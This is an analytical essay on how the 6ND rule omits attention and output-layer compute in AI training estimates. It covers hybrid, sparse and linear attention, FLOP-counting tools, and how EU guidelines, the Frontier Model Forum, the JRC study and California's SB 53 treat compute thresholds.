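The open models suggest a narrower range for closed models that use full attention and train on long sequences only near the end. The causal ratio of such models probably lies between the 5% of Llama 3.1 405B and the 32% of MiniMax-M2, with mixture-of-experts designs towards the top. A closed model that spent most of its training on sequences of 64,000 tokens or more, as DeepSeek-V4 did, would fall outside this range if it used full attention. The compute required makes such a model unlikely, but no published fact rules it out.

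## Does the fuller formula hold for models that do not use full attention?

The fuller formula works for these models only if we calculate its attention term, 12·L·A·T, separately for each layer. The original formula assumes that every layer compares each token with the whole sequence, but many recent models do this in only about a quarter of their layers. For such models, the original formula can overestimate training compute by more than 6ND underestimates it.

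### What each alternative costs

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the w most recent tokens. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the models that alternate such layers with full attention. In a sequence much longer than the window, nearly every token has a full window behind it, so the attention step takes about 12·A·w FLOP per training token, regardless of sequence length. Replacing T with w in the causal formula, 6·A·T, would give half the right figure, because that formula assumes each token attends to half the sequence on average.

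Learned sparse attention selects which tokens to attend to. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra module, the indexer, which scores all earlier tokens for each query and passes on only the k highest-scoring ones. *LiteTopK* (2026) gives k as 2,048. The attention step then takes 12·A·k FLOP per token, but the indexer still compares each token with the whole sequence.

If the indexer is trained like the rest of the model and its heads have total width S, the scoring adds about 3·S·T FLOP by the causal count. The indexer performs only the query-key step and calculates no weighted sum. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) calls this added computation modest because the indexer's vectors are short. With an indexer an eighth as wide as the model's heads combined, scoring would take a sixteenth as much computation as full attention. Beyond a length of about 65,000 tokens, it would still take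 more than attention to the 2,048 selected tokens.

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that selection takes most of the time needed to generate text at long context lengths. It proposes letting a layer reuse an earlier layer's selection, so that the later layer needs no scan. In some layers of its V4 models, DeepSeek instead shortens the scan by merging the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry before the indexer scores them. Other V4 layers merge many more tokens and attend to every merged entry, so their computation still grows with T, but slowly. At a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per generated token as V3.2, although it has more active parameters. DeepSeek counts these FLOP in 8-bit equivalents, and the indexer uses 4-bit numbers, so the raw number of operations may have fallen by less.

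*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that linear attention replaces the comparison between tokens with a running summary of fixed size, which the model updates at each token. *V-CoLA* (2026) counts the steps for the version in Qwen3.5. If keys and values both have size h, reading from the summary, updating it and reading the result take about 7·h² FLOP per head for each token in the forward pass. For heads of size 128, this is as much compute as attention over a sliding window of 224 tokens.

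State-space layers, such as Mamba, also carry a fixed-size summary. Most of their arithmetic uses parameter matrices, so 6ND already includes most of their compute.

The table gives the training cost of the attention step alone, by the causal count, for sequences much longer than w or k.

| Type of layer | FLOP per token and layer | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 6·A·T | proportional |
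| Sliding window | 12·A·w | none |
| Learned sparse attention | 12·A·k + 3·S·T | only in the selection |
| Linear attention | about 21·A·h | none |

### A worked example: a hybrid with 16 layers

Most developers who use these methods keep some full-attention layers because, as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) points out, a model with only linear attention may be worse at retrieving details from far back in the text. Usually about one layer in four uses full attention. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each full one, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found 7 full-attention layers out of 27 in Kimi-Linear-48B, close to the 24 out of 93 in Kimi K3.

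*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Stanford, gives enough detail for a full calculation. One of its models, TransformerLS, has 16 layers, 0.973 billion core parameters and 16 heads of size 128, so A is 2,048. Twelve layers use a sliding window of 128 tokens and four use full attention. For each training token, the real layer mix costs:

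- Parameters: 6 × 0.973 billion ≈ 5.84 billion FLOP
- Four full-attention layers: 6 × 4 × 2,048 × T ≈ 49,000 × T FLOP
- Twelve window layers: 12 × 12 × 2,048 × 128 ≈ 0.04 billion FLOP

The next table compares the total with the other estimates, in billions of FLOP per token. All of them leave out the output layer, which takes the same amount of compute in each case.

| Estimate | 8,000 tokens | Error | 128,000 tokens | Error |
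|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 5.84 | −7% | 5.84 | −52% |
| Real layer mix, causal count | 6.27 | | 12.2 | |
| Full attention in all layers, causal count | 7.41 | +18% | 31.0 | +155% |
| Full attention in all layers, full count | 8.98 | +43% | 56.2 | +362% |

At both lengths, the 6ND rule underestimates compute because it omits four layers' worth of comparisons, and the full-attention formula overestimates it because it includes twelve layers' worth that the model never makes. The formula's error is therefore about three times as large. The unmodified formula is more accurate than 6ND only when more than half of the layers use full attention. For Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and similar models, 6ND would probably be closer.

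The model's developers trained it on sequences of about 4,000 tokens for most experiments and 32,000 for tests of retrieval, not 128,000. The 6ND estimate is 4% too low at 4,000 tokens and up to 22% too low at 32,000. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the longest in the paper, the twelve layers would add 0.6 billion FLOP per token, or a tenth of the 6ND figure.

A design with "linear" complexity can still have an attention term that grows with T in training. The same paper presents SambaY, which mixes Mamba layers, sliding windows and a single full-attention layer. Half of the layers that follow reuse that layer's keys and values, and the other half reuse the output of the last Mamba layer. When the model processes a prompt, it can skip these later layers for every token except the last, so the computation grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. In training, the model predicts the next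 token at every position, so it runs every layer for every token. About 5 of SambaY's 16 layers then compare each token with everything before it, which is more than in TransformerLS.

Correcting the formula requires the number of layers of each type and the window or selection size. These are easy to find when a developer releases the model's configuration, which is where *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* got K3's layout. But the paper also mentions a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that its developer previewed in July 2026 without disclosing the layout.

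### Fewer attention operations for the same loss

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, studied how many attention operations a model needs to reach a given loss, a measure of prediction error. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share each key-value head. The number of query heads determines the FLOP of the attention step, and the number of key-value heads determines how much memory the stored keys and values take.

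The team used the Llama 3 design with heads of size 64 and tried 21 combinations, from 1 to 32 query heads and as many key-value heads or fewer. For each combination, they:

1. trained models of 3 million to 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 8,000 tokens, usually with 20 training tokens per parameter;
2. fitted a curve that predicts the loss from the number of parameters;
3. used the curve to find the smallest model that would reach a target loss, and calculated what it would cost to run at context lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

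The savings at 128,000 tokens were therefore calculated from models trained on much shorter sequences. To check this method, the team trained some models at several lengths. Above 8,000 tokens, the relative differences in loss between combinations changed by less than 1%.

Llama-3.2-1B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. According to *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context LLMs* (2025), a model with 8 query heads and 1 key-value head would reach the same loss at 128,000 tokens with 57.8% fewer FLOP per token and 50.8% less memory, if it had 1.8 billion parameters instead of about 1.2 billion. The paper's first version put the savings at 49.6% and 48.4%. These figures are for running the trained model. Chen and colleagues note that developers train mostly on short sequences, so the choice of heads may hardly affect training compute.

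They also trained one model of each type on 20 billion tokens in short sequences and 1 billion in sequences of 128,000 tokens. The two scored about the same on common-sense questions, 45.7% with Llama 3's number of heads and 45.5% with fewer. The model with fewer heads trained 68% faster at 128,000 tokens and was slightly better at finding a fact hidden in a long text. But both found it less than 7% of the time at that length, so the test is weak evidence about which one handles long documents better.

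In these results, the number of attention operations is a weak sign of capability. At 128,000 tokens, the Llama 3 configuration uses 2.4 times as many FLOP per token as the alternative with fewer heads and reaches the same loss. The 6ND estimate is also a weak sign, because it is 50% higher per token for the model with fewer heads, which is no better. On the fitted curve for models of 1.2 billion parameters, going from 8 heads to 32 quadruples the attention term but lowers the loss only from 2.81 to 2.76.

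Sliding windows give a similar result. On retrieval tests with 32,000 tokens, a version of TransformerLS with a 256-token window averaged 33.9%, compared with 35.5% for a model with full attention in every layer. The sliding-window model used about a quarter as many attention operations.

The savings may be smaller for more capable models. For a target loss slightly below that of an 8-billion-parameter model, the most efficient combination at 128,000 tokens had 32 query heads rather than 8, though this result is extrapolated from models with at most 1.8 billion parameters. In MiniMax's tests, models with some local attention did worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens, which also suggests that some of the attention operations these models skip matter for long inputs. Adding the attention term makes a count of operations more accurate, but not necessarily a better predictor of what the model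 can do.

### Counting operations as the code runs

A developer can run a program that counts operations during training instead of using a formula for the whole model. PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, includes one called *FlopCounterMode*. It intercepts each operation as the code runs, reads the dimensions of the matrices and applies a formula for that type of operation. *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a forum post that introduced an early version, explains that older tools could not measure the backward pass and usually counted it as twice the forward pass. That estimate leaves out activation recomputation and overcounts the first layer, whose backward pass takes fewer operations.

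The counter handles hybrids better than a single formula does, because it records what each layer runs. But it still depends on the formula for each operation, and its treatment of attention has several weaknesses:

- Masks. A comment in the source code of PyTorch's *flop counter* says that it does not account for causal attention. Its formula gives 14·A·T per token and layer, the full count for FlashAttention, even if the software skips the cancelled half.
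- Sliding windows. If a layer creates its window by masking the full table, the counter charges it for the full table. For TransformerLS at 128,000 tokens, it could report about 65 billion FLOP per token, while software that skips masked comparisons would perform about 13 billion.
- Unknown operations. The counter assigns zero FLOP to any operation that has no formula and that it cannot break down into ones that do. Custom programs for sparse or linear attention can therefore vanish from the total unless the developer supplies a formula.

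The counter also includes the operations used to recompute activations, so its total is not directly comparable with the fuller formula. The early version adds 30 to 40 microseconds per operation, which is too much for a whole production run. A developer could instead count one training step at each sequence length and multiply each count by the number of steps at that length. According to the forum discussion, the counter can run on a model without loading its parameters.

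The *Flops Profiler* in the training library DeepSpeed counts the operations in the forward pass and doubles that count for the backward pass, so it misses recomputation. The sample output in its tutorial also appears to leave out the attention comparison. For a model with a width of 8,192 and sequences of 1,024 tokens, it lists 1,099.65 billion multiply-add pairs for the attention block of one layer, all of which come from the projections and the softmax. The comparison and weighted sum should add another 69 billion, or 2% of the layer's operations, and this share would grow with the sequence length. The sample may come from an old version of the tool.

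The same profiler used to count some operations more than once. Barkhordar's *Count each module object once when aggregating flops profiler totals* describes a small model that used one layer in three places. The profiler counted the layer's total for all three uses once per place, so it reported 180,000 FLOP instead of 60,000. Language models often reuse parts this way, for example when several prediction heads share an output layer, so an older profile of such a model could be too high even if every individual count in it was correct.

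## How do current rules treat the omitted operations?

The EU's compute thresholds apply to all the operations that train a model, including attention and the output layer. Providers may use the 6ND rule as an approximation for some models, but the test for when it is accurate enough contains an error. California's law sets a threshold but gives no method for counting operations.

### The EU guidelines in force

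The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date. Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake because the day and month are the same. The EU did amend the AI Act in July 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the provisions on general-purpose models still apply as planned.

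The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission states that it will base its enforcement on them. That enforcement has begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

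The two thresholds have different legal weight:

- 10^23 FLOP is an "indicative criterion" in the guidelines. A model above it normally counts as a general-purpose model if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech falls outside, and a model below the line can fall inside if it is unusually capable.
- 10^25 FLOP comes from the AI Act itself. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the line.

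The Commission raised the lower threshold from 10^22 in the consultation paper to 10^23 in the final text, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission explains that several of its earlier examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it considered unrepresentative.

### What providers have to count

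For the 10^23 threshold, the guidelines count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10^25 threshold, they use a broader, cumulative measure that generally covers all compute contributing to the model's capabilities. The annex lists what providers may leave out of the cumulative measure, such as evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models and the recomputation of activations to save memory. Attention and the output layer are not on this list, and both feed into the gradients, so they count under either definition.

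The annex also gives a general formula, which multiplies the number of full training passes by the number of operations in each pass. A provider that uses this formula has to include the attention comparison. The annex does not mention the choice between the full count and the causal count, but its wording fits the causal count better. A comparison that the mask cancels does not affect the model's output, so it cannot contribute to a parameter update.

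The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. An operation in DeepSeek's sparse attention indexer, which works with 4-bit numbers, therefore counts as much as a 16-bit operation, even though it needs much less hardware time.

The cumulative measure also covers part of the generation step in reinforcement learning, which 6ND omits when a developer applies it only to the tokens the model learns from. A provider that trains on non-public synthetic data has to count the forward passes that produced the data, including any it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. Erben and colleagues recommended a narrower rule in their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC). Their rule would count outputs that depend on the current state of the model, as in a reinforcement learning loop,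 but not the generation of data that a developer could reuse for other models. Both rules therefore cover reinforcement learning transcripts, but only the Commission's covers reusable synthetic text.

### How much error the guidelines allow

Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result accurate within an overall margin of 30% of the reported figure. They also have to document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because some providers have to estimate compute before training ends.

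The margin and the omission ratio both use the reported estimate as their base, so we can compare them directly. A provider that reports the 6ND figure stays within the margin if the omitted operations add no more than 30% to it. But the margin covers all errors together, so if attention adds 20% and uncounted synthetic data adds 15%, the estimate falls outside the margin.

The annex has no rule for an estimate whose error margin includes a threshold. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The same could happen with any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

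Attention adds 25% to the 6ND figure for GLM-5's pre-training under the causal count, so a provider could use 6ND for this stage. Under the full count it adds 50%, so the 6ND figure fails the test.

The omission can have a larger effect when another company modifies an existing model. Under the guidelines, that company normally becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the two training runs use very different sequence lengths, the attention terms do not cancel in this ratio.

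Suppose the original model has GLM-5's dimensions and its developer trained it on 27 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. Another company then trains it on 2 trillion tokens in sequences of 131,072, with full attention and no document mask. The modification takes 7% of the original compute by 6ND (2 ÷ 27). The original took 7.35 × 10^24 FLOP by the causal count and the modification takes 2.54 × 10^24, or 35%, just over a third.

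### The error in footnote 13

The annex offers its 6·P·D formula only for some "large" dense models. Under footnote 13, a dense transformer is large if its parameter count is "significantly larger" than a twelfth of the length of the "input context" in tokens. According to the footnote, this keeps the part of the compute that depends on the context negligible.

Kaplan and colleagues stated this condition for the model's width, not its number of parameters, and a model with a width of 1,024 can have hundreds of millions of parameters.

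As written, the test excludes almost no models. A model with a context of one million tokens needs significantly more than 83,000 parameters, and a model with 600 million would fail only if its context approached 7.2 billion tokens. The smallest model in Kaplan's study, which had 768 parameters and sequences of 1,024 tokens, has nine times the required minimum. A provider therefore cannot use the footnote to tell when the attention term is large.

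Replacing "number of parameters" with "width" would fix only part of the test. The term "input context" could mean the context window or the training sequence length, and only the second determines the training compute. A model with a width of 1,024, training sequences of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 32,768 tokens has three times the required width if the training length counts, but less than half if the context window counts. "Significantly larger" also has no numerical threshold. In the older design that Kaplan and colleagues studied, a width three times the minimum still leaves an attention term equal to 33% of the 6ND figure.

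Footnote 13 also conflicts with the main text over which parameters to count. The text defines P as all parameters, while the footnote describes 6·P·D as the "non-embedding compute", which is Kaplan's narrower definition. The footnote also refers to a footnote 16, but the last footnote is number 14. These mistakes look like they were left over from editing, and the Commission could correct them without changing its policy.

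### A worked example: Model C

The annex estimates the compute of eight unnamed models to justify the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Six of the estimates use 6·P·D. Model C has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Of the language models above the threshold, it is the closest to it.

These inputs fit Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, just as Model E fits the larger Qwen3-1.7B. The following calculation assumes that this identification is right and uses these dimensions:

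- 28 layers with a width of 1,024
- 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so the total head width A is 2,048
- a gated feed-forward block with an inner width of 3,072
- a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, with one table for both the embedding and the output layer

The layers then have 440 million parameters and the shared table has 156 million, for a total of 596 million, in line with the annex. The annex does not give a training sequence length, so the calculation assumes 4,096 tokens, a common length for the main stage of pre-training.

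| What the estimate includes | Total FLOP | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Core parameters only | 0.95 × 10^23 | below |
| All parameters, as in the annex | 1.3 × 10^23 | above |
| All parameters and attention, causal count | 1.8 × 10^23 | above |
| All parameters and attention, full count | 2.3 × 10^23 | above |

The result depends on which definition of P the provider uses. If the provider follows footnote 13 and leaves out the embedding table, the model falls just under the threshold. When the output layer shares that table, leaving it out also removes the output layer's 0.34 × 10^23 FLOP, so the annex is right to use all the parameters here.

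The attention term is a larger problem, adding 39% to the annex's figure by the causal count and 79% by the full count. On these assumptions, the Commission's example falls outside the 30% margin, although it passes the test in footnote 13 by a factor of more than a million. A document mask could bring the estimate back within the margin if it reduced the effective sequence length to about 3,100 tokens or less. Any later stages on longer sequences would increase the error.

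The 6ND estimate is much closer for Model E. If Model E is Qwen3-1.7B, it has the same number of layers and the same total head width as Model C, so its attention term per token is the same. But it has almost three times as many parameters, so the term adds only 14% to the 6ND figure by the causal count.

None of this changes the classification of Model C, which is above 10^23 FLOP by any count that includes the output layer. But it makes the annex a weaker guide for providers of small models, because a reader would take the example as a case where the short formula works. The hardware-based examples are no more exact. The Commission gets 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP for Model B by assuming that the chips reached 50% of their peak speed, and a utilisation below about 46% would put the model under the threshold.

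### The Frontier Model Forum's 5% rule

The Frontier Model Forum sets a much tighter limit than the Commission does. Its brief accepts approximations that together change the total compute by less than 5%. Its examples of operations that can be ignored include the embedding, normalisation, residual additions and the small networks that choose experts in mixture-of-experts models, but not attention.

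The limit is a share of the total, but the omission ratio is relative to the 6ND figure, so it needs converting. If attention adds 25% to the 6ND figure, leaving it out lowers the total by 20% (25 ÷ 125). The table applies both limits to Model C and the five earlier models with full attention, using the causal count.

| Model | Attention ÷ 6ND | Attention ÷ total | Below the Forum's 5%? | Within the Commission's 30%? |
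|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.2% | 4.9% | barely | yes |
| Kimi K2 | 8% | 7% | no | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 12% | no | yes |
| GLM-5 | 25% | 20% | no | yes |
| MiniMax-M2 | 32% | 24% | no | no |
| Model C, at 4,096 tokens | 39% | 28% | no | no |

A developer that follows the Forum's rule therefore has to count attention for nearly every model here, and by the full count, for Llama too. The 5% rule can also require counting the output layer. "Ignoring embedding" doesn't change the total if it means leaving out only the lookup, but if it means leaving out the table shared with the output layer, it removes about 19% of Model C's total.

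The Forum does not ask for this precision in every case. Under its staged approach, a firm can start with a rough figure from chips and running time to narrow down which models need attention, then decide from the result and the threshold whether a more precise count is worthwhile. The Forum does not say how close to a threshold a model must be before a firm should make the second calculation.

### When the JRC study recommends a finer formula

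Erben and colleagues recommend applying the 6ND rule to each training phase separately, with N as the number of active parameters. They say a more detailed formula is needed when training mainly uses sequences of 100,000 tokens or more, or when the 6ND figure differs significantly from a hardware-based estimate. Their study informed the Commission but does not represent its position.

The 100,000-token threshold is too high to catch most of the error. By the causal count, attention at that length already equals 51% of the 6ND figure for Llama 3.1 405B and 390% for a model with MiniMax-M2's dimensions. GLM-5 processed only about 2% of its pre-training tokens in sequences that long, yet attention still adds 25% to its 6ND figure.

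A comparison with hardware data sounds like a better safeguard, but it can be circular. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the speed of training:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (chips × peak speed)

The hardware-based estimate multiplies utilisation by the number of chips, their peak speed and the running time. If engineers calculated utilisation as tokens per second times FLOP per token, divided by the chips' combined peak speed, then the chip count and peak speed cancel, which leaves the number of tokens times the FLOP per token. If they used 6N for the FLOP per token, the result is 6ND again, so the two estimates agree even though both omit attention. Comparing them can reveal the omission only if the utilisation comes from operation counters on the chips or from a formula that includes attention.

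Even an independent hardware estimate is too rough to reveal an omission of 10% or 25%. The study compares 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database and finds a 1.4-fold difference between the methods. It also cites earlier work in which the methods differed by up to a factor of two when some inputs were guesses.

The study's annex suggests reporting the harmonic mean of the two estimates, a kind of average that lies closer to the smaller number. If 6ND gives 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP and chip records give 1.5 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.1 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. When the smaller estimate is too low because it omits attention, the harmonic mean keeps more than half of the error.

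Erben and colleagues prefer that regulators use hardware-based measurement because it is simple, does not depend on the training technique, and lets providers keep their model designs confidential. It would also include attention automatically if the utilisation figure does. To calculate the attention term separately, a regulator needs sequence lengths. The study's main text lists these among the documents for a more comprehensive analysis, but the annex's list of documents that providers should keep omits them.

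### How US state laws define compute

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that the total includes compute for fine-tuning and later modifications. The definition does not specify a method for calculating the total or a margin of error.

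Read literally, this rule is broader than the EU's. Attention and the output layer clearly count. Recomputed activations and the comparisons that a mask cancels arguably count too, if the chips perform them. The mention of integer operations is probably meant to cover training in integer number formats, which some developers use to save time. Taken literally, it would also cover the arithmetic that software uses to track memory addresses, which no estimate of training compute includes.

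The exact compute total matters more in the final version of SB 53 than in earlier drafts. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and ended the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The heaviest duties apply only to companies above that threshold.

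CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as similar to California's SB 53. Laws with similar duties may still count operations differently, so a developer that operates in all three states has to check each definition.

California may soon ask for more figures on compute. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of experts wants developers to disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the recommendations to 16 November 2026 and reports that they need the legislature's approval. This compute is different from training compute, and models would use much of it to generate text. A formula that counts only training tokens would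 miss nearly all of it.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In late 2026 the debate in the United States turned to whether to lower the threshold tenfold. Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained why on 4 December. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarises his statement. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He argued that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute, that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone would miss capable models. He expected a lower threshold to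 affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, published the same figure that day. The 2020 paper that brought the 6ND rule into general use lists McCandlish and Kaplan as its first two authors.

On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that it would burden smaller companies and independent developers, while the largest laboratories could easily absorb the cost.

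How far this objection applies depends on which companies the rule covers as well as on the threshold. Anthropic's recommendation covers large developers, and a revenue limit like California's would exempt most of the companies Sacks has in mind. Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement, unless the figure describes other companies' models or the few largest Claude models. The two figures differ by at least a factor of ten, far more than attention in pre-training could explain.

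IT之家's two reports do not describe how Anthropic counted its operations. If Anthropic used 6ND for pre-training, adding the attention term would change the classification only of models close to the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The causal ratios of the five open models range from 5% to 32%, so at those ratios a model would cross the threshold only if its 6ND figure were above about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish put some of the models significantly below the threshold, so the attention term would not change their classification.

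Reinforcement learning could change the figures more. Kaplan pointed out that it can greatly improve a model without changing its prediction error from pre-training. 6ND can also miss the most compute at this stage, because on long transcripts the true compute per token can be several times the 6ND figure. A total that covers pre-training alone, or that applies 6ND to the tokens used for learning, could therefore put a model below a threshold that its full training exceeds.

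At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the choice of formula would come closer to deciding whether an open model with published dimensions crosses it. Llama 3.1 405B is at about four times the threshold by any count, and Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 are well below it. GLM-5's pre-training took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the causal count, so its later training stages would need to add only 16% to cross the threshold. By the 6ND count, they would need to add 46%.

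## Should regulators require a fuller formula?

A fuller formula would make most estimates more accurate with little extra work for developers. However, the thresholds themselves are rough, and a formula that suits today's models may not suit the next ones. Regulators would probably do better to let developers choose their formula, but require them to count attention compute when their 6ND figure is just below a threshold.

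### The case for requiring one

The European Commission lets providers use any method they judge to be accurate within 30%. A provider that uses 6ND can judge this only if it knows roughly how much the rule leaves out. That requires the number of layers, the total head width, the number of active parameters and the mean sequence length in training. With these numbers, the provider can calculate the attention term in one step, so it has little reason to leave it out of the total.

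This argument is weaker for large dense models like Llama 3.1 405B, where attention reaches 30% of the 6ND figure only in very long sequences. An engineer who knows that nearly all of the training used much shorter sequences can skip the calculation. In a mixture-of-experts model like MiniMax-M2, attention reaches 30% in sequences of ordinary length.

Developers already have the inputs for a fuller formula. Engineers who measure training efficiency routinely include attention, as in the DeepSeek and Megatron-LM calculations above. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers design the architecture one to three months before training and settle the final configuration in the last two weeks. A provider that has to notify the Commission before training starts can therefore calculate the attention term from the planned sequence lengths.

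Leaving out attention can also change which rules apply. If a developer reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule and attention adds 31%, about as much as for MiniMax-M2, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. If 6ND figures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, adding 31% for attention would move 12% of the models with 6ND figures between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP above the threshold. Adding 5% would move 2% of them.

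Leaving out attention always lowers the estimate, so a developer near a threshold has a reason to prefer 6ND. Two developers with identical training runs could also report different totals if they used different formulas.

### The case against

Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission calling it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Disagreements about where to put the threshold are also much larger than the attention term. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so that it captures only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That change would affect far more models than including the attention term, which would add 5% to 32% to compute estimates.

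Regulators have to choose a rough threshold by judgement, but this does not justify a rough count of training compute. Once the threshold is set, two identical training runs should get the same classification.

Opponents can also point out that the European Commission used 6ND for six of the eight estimates behind its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so a fuller formula would compare new models with a threshold based on a narrower count. This would matter little in practice. The Commission's estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the only model below the threshold, Model A, would need 33% more compute to cross it. If each estimate had been 10% to 40% higher, 10^23 would still have been a natural round number to choose.

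Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because the fuller formula needs details of the model's design and training that 6ND does not. Erben and colleagues note that developers may consider architecture and dataset size proprietary, and that chip utilisation is usually less sensitive. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, describes even total training compute as potentially "highly sensitive information".

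A developer could meet this concern by giving the regulator the total and the percentage that attention adds, and keeping the inputs on file. The EU already requires providers to document the design of their models and training processes, and to provide the documentation on request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can issue binding requests for it and fine providers that give incorrect answers. The first requests, in August 2026, were about safety, security, copyright and training data. The Commission has also promised to protect trade secrets it obtains this way, so the concern applies mainly to rules that would make developers publish the inputs.

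A fixed formula would also become outdated. If it included the attention term for every layer, it would overestimate the compute of hybrid models such as Kimi K3. Erben and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, BitNet, whose parameters take only two values, so additions replace most multiplications. They suggest the coefficient in 6ND could fall to 0.16 for such models. But they derive that figure from the energy each operation uses, while the Commission counts all operations equally. Regulators would need to settle questions like this each time they revised a formula.

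Companies that modify another developer's model would find a fuller formula hardest to apply. In the EU, such a company has to check whether its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The industry respondents point out that original developers are expected to report compute to the authorities, not to downstream companies. A company that counted attention in its own run but had only a 6ND figure for the original would overestimate the ratio. In the earlier example of a GLM-5-like model trained on 2 trillion tokens in long sequences, the ratio would be 39% instead of 35%.

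### The comparison of 23 models

Erben and colleagues offer the best evidence that other errors are larger. They took 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to estimate training compute both from the model's parameters and from the chips used. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Regressing one on the other gave an R² of 0.897, so they are closely correlated. However, a high R² is easy to get when models differ enormously in size, and it does not show that any single pair agrees.

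A 40% gap is larger than the attention term in any of the five open models by the causal count. But this does not show that the term is unimportant, because the gap combines errors in the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. Hardware-based estimates depend on chip utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. If the parameter-based estimates left out attention, that omission could account for some of the gap.

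A developer that counts operations from its own model design does not need to know chip utilisation. It knows its active parameters and training tokens almost exactly, so omitting attention is often the largest remaining error in its pre-training estimate. The 1.4-fold gap is therefore a better reason not to rely on chip records than to leave out the attention term.

Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean of the 6ND and hardware-based estimates to decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each is within a factor of 1.18 of this mean. But the mean corrects only part of any omission, as does the harmonic mean in their annex. For GLM-5's pre-training, the geometric mean would still be 11% too low even if the hardware-based estimate were perfectly accurate.

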